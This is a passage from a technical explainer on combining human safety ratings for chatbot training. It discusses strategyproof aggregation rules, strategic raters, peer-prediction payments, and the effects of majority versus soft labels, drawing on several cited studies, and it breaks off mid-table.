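The median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. If a rater's honest score is above the median, reporting a higher score doesn't change the median, and reporting a lower one either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from their honest score. The same argument works in reverse for a rater below the median, and a rater whose score is the median already has the result they want.

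The proof assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning each rater has one ideal label and likes a result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that the other rules that work under this assumption are all medians with some fixed ratings added to the real ones. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, restate the theorem for statistics. A rule that treats all *n* raters alike and never goes outside the range of their scores is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of those scores and *n* − 1 fixed values, called phantoms. They add that this still holds when raters must report scores within a fixed scale, as in safety rating.

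With ten raters, the developer chooses nine phantoms. If five are at 0 and four at 4, the label is the lower median of the raters' scores. If two are at 0 and seven at 4, the label is the third-highest score, which is 4 for the fasting plan. This second rule lets three raters determine a severe label without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6, gives a rule closer to the mean. If everyone else reports 0, one rater who reports 4 raises the label to 0.4, three raise it to 1.2, and it takes all ten to reach 4. The fasting plan gets 1.2, the same result as the mean once everyone has exaggerated. The results match because of a general principle that Caragiannis and colleagues point to. A developer can work out each rater's best lie and build it into the rule, so that raters no longer need to tell it.

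| Rule | Honest result | Best report for a rater who believes 1 | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly spaced phantoms | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Third-highest score | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A rule can have a high breakdown point without being strategyproof. The trimmed mean limits the damage from a few careless raters, but a rater who believes the correct rating is 1 can still report 2 and get exactly the result they want.

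Strategyproofness also makes it harder to estimate the average opinion. Caragiannis and colleagues calculate the worst-case error for a very large random panel. On a 0–4 scale, the median can differ from the population's mean by two points, for instance when slightly more than half of the raters give 0 and the rest give 4. With evenly spaced phantoms, the error can reach one point. If half the raters give 0 and half give 2, the rule returns 2 although the mean is 1. No other rule covered by Moulin's theorem has a smaller worst-case error. By contrast, the ordinary mean of honest ratings becomes exact as the panel grows.

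### Where the guarantee fails

With an even number of raters, statisticians usually average the two middle scores, which breaks the guarantee. Suppose the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The two middle scores average 2.5. If the rater who believes 1 reports 0, the result falls to 2, which is closer to 1. A developer can avoid this by always taking the lower or the upper median, or by adding one fixed rating to make the number of ratings odd.

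Honesty is always a best reply under the median, but it isn't the only one. If all ten raters report 3, no single rater can change the result, even if everyone believes the answer is harmless. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median has many such equilibria, including some where every voter would prefer a different outcome. For a single quantity, the mean has only one equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for every voter. In practice, the bad equilibria under the median probably matter little unless raters coordinate.

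The guarantee also covers only raters who want the score itself to be right. Under majority judgment, which ranks answers by their median grades, raters who care about which answer wins can have a reason to misreport. Suppose three raters score the harm of the fasting plan as 0, 2 and 4 and, in the same order, the harm of a cautious reply as 3, 1 and 3. The medians are 2 and 3, so the plan wins as the less harmful answer. The second rater prefers the cautious reply and can make it win by reporting 4 for the plan, which raises the plan's median to 4.

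Raters can sometimes gain by lying when labels have several parts. A developer might store separate scores for physical harm, misinformation and bias, which makes each rating a point in three-dimensional space. One natural extension of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as the point where the raters' pulls balance if each rater pulls towards their own rating with equal force. Exaggerating doesn't make a rater's pull any stronger, but it can change its direction. In a simple example with three raters, one rater can lie to get a result closer to what they want, and the honest result is about 1.15 times as far from it.

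El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit in general. The extreme cases need a rater whose ideal is in a very precise spot, so they are probably rare. When many ratings come from a smooth distribution, the possible gain is limited and depends on how lopsided the distribution is. If most disagreement is about one dimension, such as whether the chatbot should discuss fasting at all, raters gain by emphasizing that dispute in their reports and playing down their views on everything else. This makes the reports look more polarized, which gives other raters more reason to do the same. A developer can reduce the incentive by weakening the pull along the disputed dimension, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right correction.

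Taking the median of each component of the ratings separately is strategyproof for a single rater, but not for a group acting together. It can also produce a combination that makes no sense. Suppose three raters divide 100% among "safe", "needs caution" and "unsafe", and each puts all of it on a different class. The median for every class is 0%, so the label gives no probability to any of them. The geometric median here gives each class a third.

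### Yes-or-no votes

A rater who can only flag or pass an item cannot exaggerate. If an extra flag never changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe", a rater does best by flagging the item when they want it labeled "unsafe" and passing it otherwise. Majority vote and every other quota rule meet this condition, so they are strategyproof for a single yes-or-no label.

Asking raters to report their confidence lets them exaggerate again. A rater who is 70% sure that the fasting plan is unsafe can report 100% to raise an average. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare this to the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to increase their influence on a combined forecast.

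Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the yes-or-no argument to a model that faces many choices between two options. If a separate vote settles each choice, and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win, no rater can gain by lying. They show that standard training on pooled comparisons approaches such a voting rule if raters always choose the option they prefer and the training questions match those the model later faces. The trained model then picks each option about as often as raters did.

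Raters who sometimes choose the option they like less can exaggerate a weak preference by always choosing the option they prefer. In the earlier served-or-withheld example, "serve" won only 38% of comparisons because the six raters who slightly preferred it often chose "withhold". If four of those six chose "serve" every time, it would win more than half. Those four would each gain 0.1 in utility, but average utility across all ten raters would fall from 0.64 to 0.30.

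Raters can also gain by lying in separate yes-or-no comparisons once the developer combines them to choose among three or more answers. Under the Borda rule, the cautious reply beat the fasting plan by 14 wins to 13. If two of the six raters who like the plan best falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious reply, the cautious reply drops to 12 wins and the plan comes first. The same lie works with an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward model, which ranks answers as Borda does.

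### One rater against the rest

Some raters may care about the finished chatbot instead of any single label. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each rater compares a fixed set of answer pairs and has a private reward, a weighted sum of known features of an answer. A strategic rater invents false weights and responds to every pair as someone with those weights would. The developer wants the chatbot to maximise the raters' average reward.

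Suppose the features are practical detail and clear warnings. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warnings. Rater 1 pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like detail.

| | Detail | Warning | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 1's claimed reward | Rater 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If rater 1 makes the false claim, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

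The same lie also works under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. Suppose rater 2 instead gives detail and warnings a weight of 0.5 each, and so values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. With honest reports, A is better for the worst-off rater. If rater 1 claims to get nothing from A, the lowest reward under A appears to be 0, so the method switches to B. Any rule that protects whoever seems worst off gives raters a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are, which is a serious problem for using such rules to protect minorities.

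A single liar can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose nine of ten raters care only about a feature that answer A has a lot of. Each gives it a weight of 1/9, so A is worth about 1 to them in total. The tenth rater cares about a second feature, and answer B has 0.01 of it. B also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth rater claims a weight of 1 for the third feature, the developer picks B. The tenth rater gains 0.01, and the panel's total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

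Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one lying rater can ruin Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. Their example uses ten raters and depends on the other nine each having such a small stake that one inflated claim can outweigh them all. If each of the nine had a weight of 1, the tenth couldn't change the result. The proof therefore doesn't show that one liar would usually ruin such a method.

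### What every strategyproof method gives up

A developer might respond by using only strategyproof methods, but a theorem from the 1970s limits what those methods can do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may have any ranking and three or more outcomes can win, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Moulin's medians avoid this result only because they assume single-peaked rankings, but chatbot answers rarely line up on one scale that every rater accepts.

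Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that, with *k* raters, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average reward. Their proof turns any election into a training problem with one feature per answer. Each rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it has to either follow one rater or choose between only two answers.

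Suppose one of ten raters likes the fasting plan best and the cautious reply second, while the other nine like the cautious reply best and the plan least. A rule that always picks the first rater's favorite would choose the plan, for a total reward of about 1, although the cautious reply would give almost 10. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers can do even worse, because both might be worthless to everyone.

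Randomising doesn't help, because Gibbard also proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed outcomes. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, which they value almost as much. A lottery over dictators always picks one rater's favourite, which the other nine value at almost nothing, and never picks the shared second choice.

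If no answer has negative value for anyone, a developer can achieve the limit of 1/*k* by picking a rater at random and using their favourite answer. Each rater then has a one-in-*k* chance of getting an answer at least as good for them as the best compromise. That guarantee is poor and gets worse as the panel grows, whereas the distortion results for honest raters limit the loss to a factor that doesn't depend on the number of raters.

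This is consistent with Wojtowicz and colleagues' result that standard training can be strategyproof. In their model, each question has two options and the chatbot picks between them in proportion to the votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the chatbot choose among many answers and allow every possible ranking of them. Real chatbots are closer to the second model, since they can answer a prompt in a huge number of ways.

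### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/*k* limit by assuming that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently of the others. For example, if average detail and average warning can each range from −1 to 1, every combination of the two is possible. Geometrically, the achievable combinations fill a box. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their comparisons, choosing the weights that make their choices most likely.
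2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the rater's reported weights. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and compute the median weight for every feature. Repeat this for all possible selections to get a set of possible medians.
4. For each way the chatbot could behave, find its lowest reward under any of these medians.
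5. Train the chatbot to behave in the way for which this lowest reward is highest.

Under the box assumption, each feature can be decided separately. For example, the best chatbot warns as much as possible if the median weight on warnings is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so raters are in effect casting a yes-or-no vote on each feature and can't gain by exaggerating.

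Without the box, the median lets a rater gain by misreporting, even when the developer knows the reported weights exactly. Suppose the chatbot can give only answers A and B from the table, and three raters' weights on detail and warnings are (1, 0.4), (0.3, 1) and (0.3, 0). The medians are 0.3 and 0.4, which favour A. The first rater slightly prefers B and can make it win by claiming a weight of −1 on warnings, which lowers the median for warnings to 0. Real features often trade off in this way. For example, a chatbot can't give complete instructions for a ten-day fast without giving the reader something dangerous to follow.

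Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most

κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the chatbot might behave. Making four times as many comparisons halves the bound. A false report could push the chatbot towards almost any behaviour, so the comparisons have to cover all of it and not just the behaviour that is best for the panel.

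The bound on how far the chatbot falls short of the best average reward is, on the same terms,

√(*d*/*k*) + κ\* *k*√(*d*/*n*),

where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second from growing when the panel doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many in total.

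The first term also needs a condition that the proof leaves out. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median of the raters' weights approaches the average as the panel grows, if extreme weights are rare. This is true when the weights are symmetric around the average, but not in general. Suppose 30% of raters give warnings a weight of 1 and 70% give them −0.1. The average weight is 0.23, so warnings are worth including. But the median is −0.1 however many raters take part, so the method removes them.

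*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) presents a family of methods for fitting a linear model to scores from strategic people. Even a group acting together can't gain by lying, however many features the model uses. This holds only if each person has single-peaked preferences and can misreport only the score, not the item's features. Large neural networks don't fit this setting, though a simple classifier trained on fixed text features might come close.

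### Raters who want influence

Hao and Duan prove that the median is untruthful when raters have a different goal from Moulin's. Moulin's raters care where the label ends up, while Hao and Duan's want their own reports to count for as much as possible over many rounds. Under the median, only the middle report counts. A rater who sincerely gives the fasting plan a 4 has no chance of being in the middle, so they gain by reporting whatever they expect others to report. In equilibrium, everyone reports the same number, which may not match anyone's opinion.

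Their alternative gives each rater a weight and updates it after every round. Raters state the probability that people will prefer one answer to another, and the developer later observes which answer users preferred. The new weight is the old one multiplied by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α controls how quickly weights change. Someone who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so honesty costs them the least weight. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If every question were like this one, an honest rater would finish with about three times the weight of someone who always reported 100%.

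Hao and Duan prove that, as the number of rounds grows, their rule's average error per round approaches the most accurate rater's error or a lower value. Plain averaging and the median don't have this guarantee. In simulations with made-up preferences, their rule also did better than both.

The method needs an outcome to check reports against, which safety work often lacks. A developer may never learn whether someone who followed the fasting plan was hurt, and users may prefer a dangerous answer to a safe one. The method also doesn't deter raters who care more about the chatbot than about their own weight. In the last round, for instance, such a rater has no future weight to lose and can exaggerate freely. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that raters care about the chatbot's final behaviour. For paid raters who may never use the chatbot, Hao and Duan's assumption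 may be closer to the truth.

### Paying for honesty

Payments can give raters a reason to be honest even when the aggregation rule alone doesn't. Several proposals for chatbot training build on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their report causes to others. In the example with two raters, rater 1's lie changes the chosen answer from A to B and lowers rater 2's reward by 0.5. Rater 1 would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25, so lying would leave them worse off. If rater 1 is honest, A wins and they pay nothing.

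This works if the developer can express everyone's reward in money, which is awkward when the reward is someone else's safety. The developer also usually pays the raters and cannot charge them. Hao and Duan object that billing would be complicated, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Peer prediction instead pays raters according to how well their reports predict other people's reports, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives the intuition that honest, informative answers are more useful for predicting the truth, and so for predicting what others report. The paper scores each language model by how much its answers help a second model predict a third model's answers, and reports that this method resists deception.

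For human raters, suppose again that 10% of answers are harmful and that each rater flags 60% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones. If one rater sincerely flags an answer, the chance that a second rater also flags it is 36%. If the first rater sees no problem, the chance is about 7%. The developer uses the first rater's report to choose one of these two forecasts of the second rater's report, and pays the first rater more when the forecast's squared error is smaller. A rater who has noticed a problem expects a squared error of 0.23 if they flag the answer and 0.32 if they don't, so they expect to earn more by flagging it.

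This payment rule has two weaknesses that matter for safety. If everyone agrees to report "safe" every time, they predict each other almost perfectly and earn more than honest raters would. The rule also discourages the minority reports that the developer most needs, because someone who sees a danger that others miss loses money by reporting it. Suppose a rater with experience of eating disorders recognises the risk in the fasting plan and knows that other raters will flag it only 5% of the time. Flagging the plan gives an expected error of 0.15, against 0.05 for staying silent, so the rater earns less by flagging it.

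### Whether real raters do this

There is some experimental evidence that people exaggerate when the outcome is the mean of their votes. In Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, participants voted on how to divide a fixed budget among public projects. Under the mean, they cast the extreme votes that theory predicts, at least when the best strategy was easy to work out. Results under a version of the median were more mixed.

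There is much less evidence about safety raters. Puppe and Rollmann studied budgets, Hao and Duan simulated their raters, and Kleine Buening and colleagues relied on worst-case proofs. None of them observed people labelling chatbot answers, so their work doesn't show how common strategic rating is in practice.

The risk probably depends on who does the rating. A contractor who doesn't know the aggregation rule, can't see other scores and will never use the chatbot has little reason to try to influence its behaviour. But if the developer drops or pays less to raters who often disagree with the majority, the contractor has a reason to hide sincere disagreement, much like the raters in Hao and Duan's model. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are affected by the chatbot's behaviour, and an organised group could try to change it.

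A developer could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the raters that the mean will decide each label and the other half that the lower median will. If the first group gives noticeably more 0s and 4s than the second to the same items, some raters in the first group are probably rating strategically.

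## What a model learns from hard and soft labels

The format of the label affects what a model learns, even when every rater is careful and honest. Suppose 70% of all potential raters would flag a certain kind of answer, and a developer trains a classifier on many such answers. If each answer has a soft label from five raters, the labels average 70%, so the classifier learns to give these answers a 70% chance of being unsafe. If each has a majority label from five raters, 84% of the labels are "unsafe", as in the jury theorem calculation, and the classifier learns to predict 84%. With a hundred raters per answer, over 99.99% of the majority labels are "unsafe", and the classifier learns to predict nearly 100%.

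The 84% figure is the correct chance that most of a new panel of five would flag the answer, but it is wrong as an estimate of the share of people who object. If each item is assumed to have one true label, a larger panel should also make the classifier more certain.

The difference matters most when a developer blocks answers at a threshold below 50%. If 30% of all raters would flag the fasting plan, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would flag it 16% of the time. At a threshold of 20%, the plan would pass under a classifier trained on majority labels, which would estimate a 16% chance that it is unsafe, but would be blocked under one trained on soft labels, which would estimate 30%.

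A developer who knows the panel size can correct for the effect of majority voting by adjusting the classifier's threshold. When 20% of raters would flag an item, a majority of five flags it about 6% of the time, so a 6% threshold on the majority-trained classifier is equivalent to a threshold of 20% of raters. With a hundred raters, the corrected threshold would be far below one in a billion, and no classifier can estimate probabilities that small.

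### Every rating or only the majority

Cheng, Asi and Duchi compare the two kinds of training mathematically in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026). In their model, each item has numerical features, such as how much practical detail an answer gives. A weighted sum of the features gives the item a score, and a logistic curve turns the score into the chance that a rater flags it. All raters share the same weights and rate independently. The developer has *n* items with *m* ratings each and estimates the weights by logistic regression, using either all the ratings or only the majority labels.

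The estimate can be wrong in the relative sizes of the weights or in their overall size. The relative sizes determine which items the classifier puts above a 50% chance of being unsafe, and therefore how accurate it is. The overall size affects only how confident it is, so doubling every weight leaves each verdict unchanged but turns a prediction of 70% into 84%. Taking the majority of five raters has almost exactly the same effect.

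The table gives the results for large *n* and *m* when the features follow a normal distribution.

| | All ratings | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the relative weights, if the model of the raters is right | falls as 1/*m* | falls as 1/√*m* |
| Overall size of the weights, if it is right | correct | too large, by a factor that grows as √*m* |
| Error variance of the relative weights, if it is wrong | stops falling as *m* grows | falls as 1/√*m* |

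If the model is right, going from 25 to 100 raters per item cuts the error variance to a quarter with all ratings, but only to half with majority labels.

Majority labels lose information because most items have a near-certain majority. With a hundred raters, the outcome is in doubt only for items that roughly 45 to 55% of people would flag. For every other item, the label shows which side of 50% opinion is on but not how far. An item that 70% would flag gets the same label as one that 95% would flag, although 70 flags and 95 flags are very different evidence about the weights. As the number of raters *m* grows, the range of doubtful items narrows in proportion to 1/√*m*, so a larger share of the ratings is wasted.

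The overconfidence also grows quickly with the number of raters. Cheng and colleagues derive equations which imply that, for a large panel of *m* raters, the predicted log-odds are about 0.9√*m* times too large. With a hundred raters, that is a factor of nine, so an item that 55% of people would flag gets a prediction of about 86%.

A developer can't detect this from the majority labels alone. Labels from panels of five raters who each flag an item with 70% probability look exactly like labels from a single rater who flags it with 84% probability. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that no method can recover the correct level of confidence from majority labels unless the developer knows how many raters there were and what shape their curve has.

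How much worse a classifier does when trained on majority labels instead of every rating also depends on the items. The difference is small if most items divide raters almost evenly. It grows if very few do, and a larger panel can then make the classifier trained on majority labels worse. When almost every majority label is nearly certain, many boundaries separate the safe items from the unsafe ones perfectly, and the training data give little basis for choosing among them. A safety dataset that contains muffin recipes and bomb instructions but very few borderline items could have this problem.

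### When the model of the raters is wrong

Now suppose that 70% of raters would flag an item, but the best logistic fit gives 80%, perhaps because some raters click at random and flatten the real curve. More ratings would estimate the 70% more precisely but wouldn't close the ten-point gap. Other items have gaps of other sizes, so the estimated weights depend partly on which items are in the dataset, and reducing that error takes more items rather than more raters.

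The gap hardly matters with majority labels, because a large panel almost always labels the item "unsafe" whether the true share is 70% or 80%. Any curve that crosses 50% at the same point produces nearly the same labels, so the developer can find the boundary without knowing the curve's shape. Majority labels therefore keep their slower improvement when the model is wrong, although they still make the classifier overconfident.

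A developer can sometimes get the benefits of both. Cheng and colleagues show that the error variance again falls as 1/*m* if the developer first estimates each rater's curve, for instance with a method that measures reliability, and then refits the classifier to all the ratings. This works only if the estimates become accurate as the data grow.

The theory covers only a mild kind of wrong model. Raters may differ in reliability, but they all share the same weights, and each is more likely than not to flag an item on the unsafe side. Three raters who score the fasting plan 4 because they are thinking of readers with eating disorders don't fit this description. They give weight to something the others ignore, so there is no single set of weights to recover. The theorem therefore supports using majority labels when raters differ in care or skill, but not when they differ in values.

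Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images. In one dataset, 39 people had labelled each of 108 photographs as one of two similar species of blue bird. Both methods improved as the number of raters rose towards 35, but training on all labels gave better accuracy and calibration. In another dataset, about 50 people had sorted each of 10,000 small pictures into ten classes. More than 80% of the pictures had a unanimous label, so the two methods barely differed on the full set. On the 441 pictures with at most 90% agreement, training on all labels was again better.

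A third test, with simulated raters, compared majority voting with two methods that estimate rater reliability, including Dawid-Skene. Both methods gave lower error than majority voting, and the error fell further when the team trained on the methods' estimated probabilities instead of rounding them to hard labels. Training on all the individual labels gave the lowest error, although the team had generated those labels from the same kind of model it then fitted.

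### What soft labels improve

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft labels more directly in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained a small network on top of a fixed pretrained model, using either hard or soft labels, and repeated this with ten random starts. The three datasets contained judgments of whether one sentence follows from another (ChaosNLI), ratings of how polite a text is (POPQUORN), and labels for the harder images from the collection with about 50 raters per image (CIFAR-10H). They measured accuracy and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the raters' shares and grows as the two differ more.

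| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, harder images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI and made no detectable difference to accuracy on the other two datasets. They reduced divergence on all three. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the image dataset alone. The other two reductions are 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%.

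Some reduction in KL divergence was almost guaranteed, because cross-entropy loss on soft labels equals KL divergence plus a constant, so the soft-label models were trained to minimize the quantity that the test measured. The more informative result is that they lost no accuracy. Their uncertainty also correlated more closely with the raters' disagreement. On ChaosNLI, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is a clear improvement but still weak.

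In comparisons like this, some of the apparent benefit of soft labels can also come from correcting wrong labels. Researchers often make such corrections when they collect several new ratings per item, and the corrections alone may improve the model. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of soft labels from the effect of corrections using images of digits. Some were handwritten, and others were ambiguous shapes that a computer had generated by blending two digits, with original labels from another model. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit, and an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones.

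The team trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most capable of the three networks. "Disputed" images are those the raters didn't all agree on.

| Images | Change from relabelling | Further change from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
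| Generated, unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Generated, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Most of the improvement for the generated images with unanimous ratings came from fixing the labels. Anyone who compared only the original labels with the new soft ones would have credited soft labels with almost 19 points of improvement instead of 4.

Soft labels had a larger effect on divergence, but only for disputed images. On disputed handwritten images, divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels, while on unanimous ones it stayed at about 0.18. Soft labels made the network less certain about the images people disagreed on without making it worse on the easy ones. Pavlovic and colleagues got these results with six raters per image instead of the 50 in earlier work, though they tested only small networks on images of single digits.

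### Posts that divide their raters

The evidence on hateful content looks less favourable. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Nearly half of the training posts had at least one dissenting label. The study fine-tuned three versions of the same small language model, one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each rater. The last column of the table gives the models' average confidence in their wrong answers on posts where raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

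| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Soft labels didn't improve accuracy on disputed posts, and separate outputs lowered it. The study concludes that no change in training can make up for what majority voting discards, and that the solution is to change how people collect labels.

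There may have been no accuracy to recover. The study doesn't state which label counted as correct, but it was presumably the majority vote of the same three raters. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority label is "hate speech" exactly 60% of the time. A classifier that knew the true shares would always predict "hate speech", so it would match the majority label on only 60% of these split posts. An accuracy of 58% may therefore be close to the best any classifier can achieve on posts like these.

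The drop in confidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.50 is better than one with 0.71, since a developer can send uncertain cases to a human. But a model that was less confident in all its answers, including the correct ones, would show the same drop. To show better calibration, the study would have had to compare the models' confidence with how often they were right.

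Some evidence suggests that the splits weren't just carelessness. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They seem to have read the post the same way but disagreed about when a post counts as hateful rather than offensive. A soft label records that kind of split, but with three raters it can only show one third against two thirds, whatever the balance of opinion in the population.

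### One output per rater

The third HateXplain model shares most of its network between raters but ends in a separate output layer, or head, for each of 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 posts. Each head learns from the posts its rater labelled. To classify a new post, the model averages the probabilities from all the heads.

In that average, the majority's heads outweigh the minority's, much as they did in the final vote in *Dealing with Disagreements*. The average also estimates the opinion of the whole pool of 106 raters, while the test label comes from the three who happened to rate that post. On disputed posts labeled "offensive", this model was right 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels.

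Earlier results for this design are mixed. It did well in *Dealing with Disagreements*, but a similar model in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) failed to beat a single-output baseline in a competition on four datasets. The team argued that the competition's metrics measured the overall level of disagreement, while its model was meant to capture who disagreed and how.

This is a fair objection. Separate outputs are most useful to a developer who wants something other than the average, such as the prediction for a chosen jury or for the strictest tenth of raters. A test that scores only the average can't show that benefit. The HateXplain study didn't weight the heads by group, because the dataset has no information about who the raters were.

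### Safety fine-tuning

All of these experiments trained classifiers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the handling of disagreement affects the text a chatbot writes. For the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, and each had about three raters. One question was whether the answer was toxic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Raters differed on about 85% of the answers.

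The team combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each resulting set to fine-tune seven language models that lacked safety training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better-rated of two answers more likely, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

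| How the team combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest grade | −0.229 |
| Most common grade | −0.158 |
| One rater's grade | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that majority voting weakens safety training by suppressing it.

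The comparison is seriously confounded because the five training sets differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while the rules that produce one label per answer give at most 1,761. If raters differed on 85% of the answers, the unanimous set has only about 260 labels, and its size alone could explain why training on it had so little effect. Ali and colleagues report no comparison with equal amounts of data, although they did equalise the number of ratings when they compared groups of raters.

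The result for the mean partly answers this objection. The mean and the most common grade both give one label per answer, so the amount of data can't easily explain why the mean reduced toxicity by 45% more. The mean also did almost as well as keeping every rating.

But the experiment is also weak evidence against majority voting on safe-or-unsafe labels. Three people using a five-point scale often choose three different grades, and the team broke such ties at random. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, three-way ties would occur on 48% of answers. The "majority" label is then one rater's opinion, which probably explains why the rule did hardly better than using a single rater. With a yes-or-no question, three raters always produce a majority. The experiment is better evidence for averaging a graded scale than for preserving disagreement. It also fits the theoretical advantage of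 grades, since the mean uses how severe each rating is.

The team also compared rating scales. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three grades and 0.198 for two. The team made the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and the two-grade version dropped every "neutral" answer, so here too the amount of data may have contributed to the difference. The result shows that training lowers toxicity less when grades are discarded after collection, but people asked a yes-or-no question from the start might answer differently.

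How the team combined the ratings mattered more than who rated the answers. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking the most common grade was 0.084.

Toxicity scores also don't measure how faithfully a model learned its raters' views. If most raters had found blunt answers acceptable, a model that learned their views correctly would have written blunter text and scored worse on toxicity. When two raters rank a pair of answers in opposite ways, fine-tuning on both ratings pushes the chatbot in opposite directions. It learns a compromise rather than two separate opinions, much as a classifier does with a soft label.

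### Scoring a model when raters disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from how they scored their models. Suppose one classifier gives the fasting plan a 5% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 30%, and the test data is the ten raters' labels, three of which flag the plan as unsafe. Log loss is the cross-entropy penalty for a single label, so lower is better.

| Test | Classifier that predicts 5% | Classifier that predicts 30% |
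|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | correct | correct |
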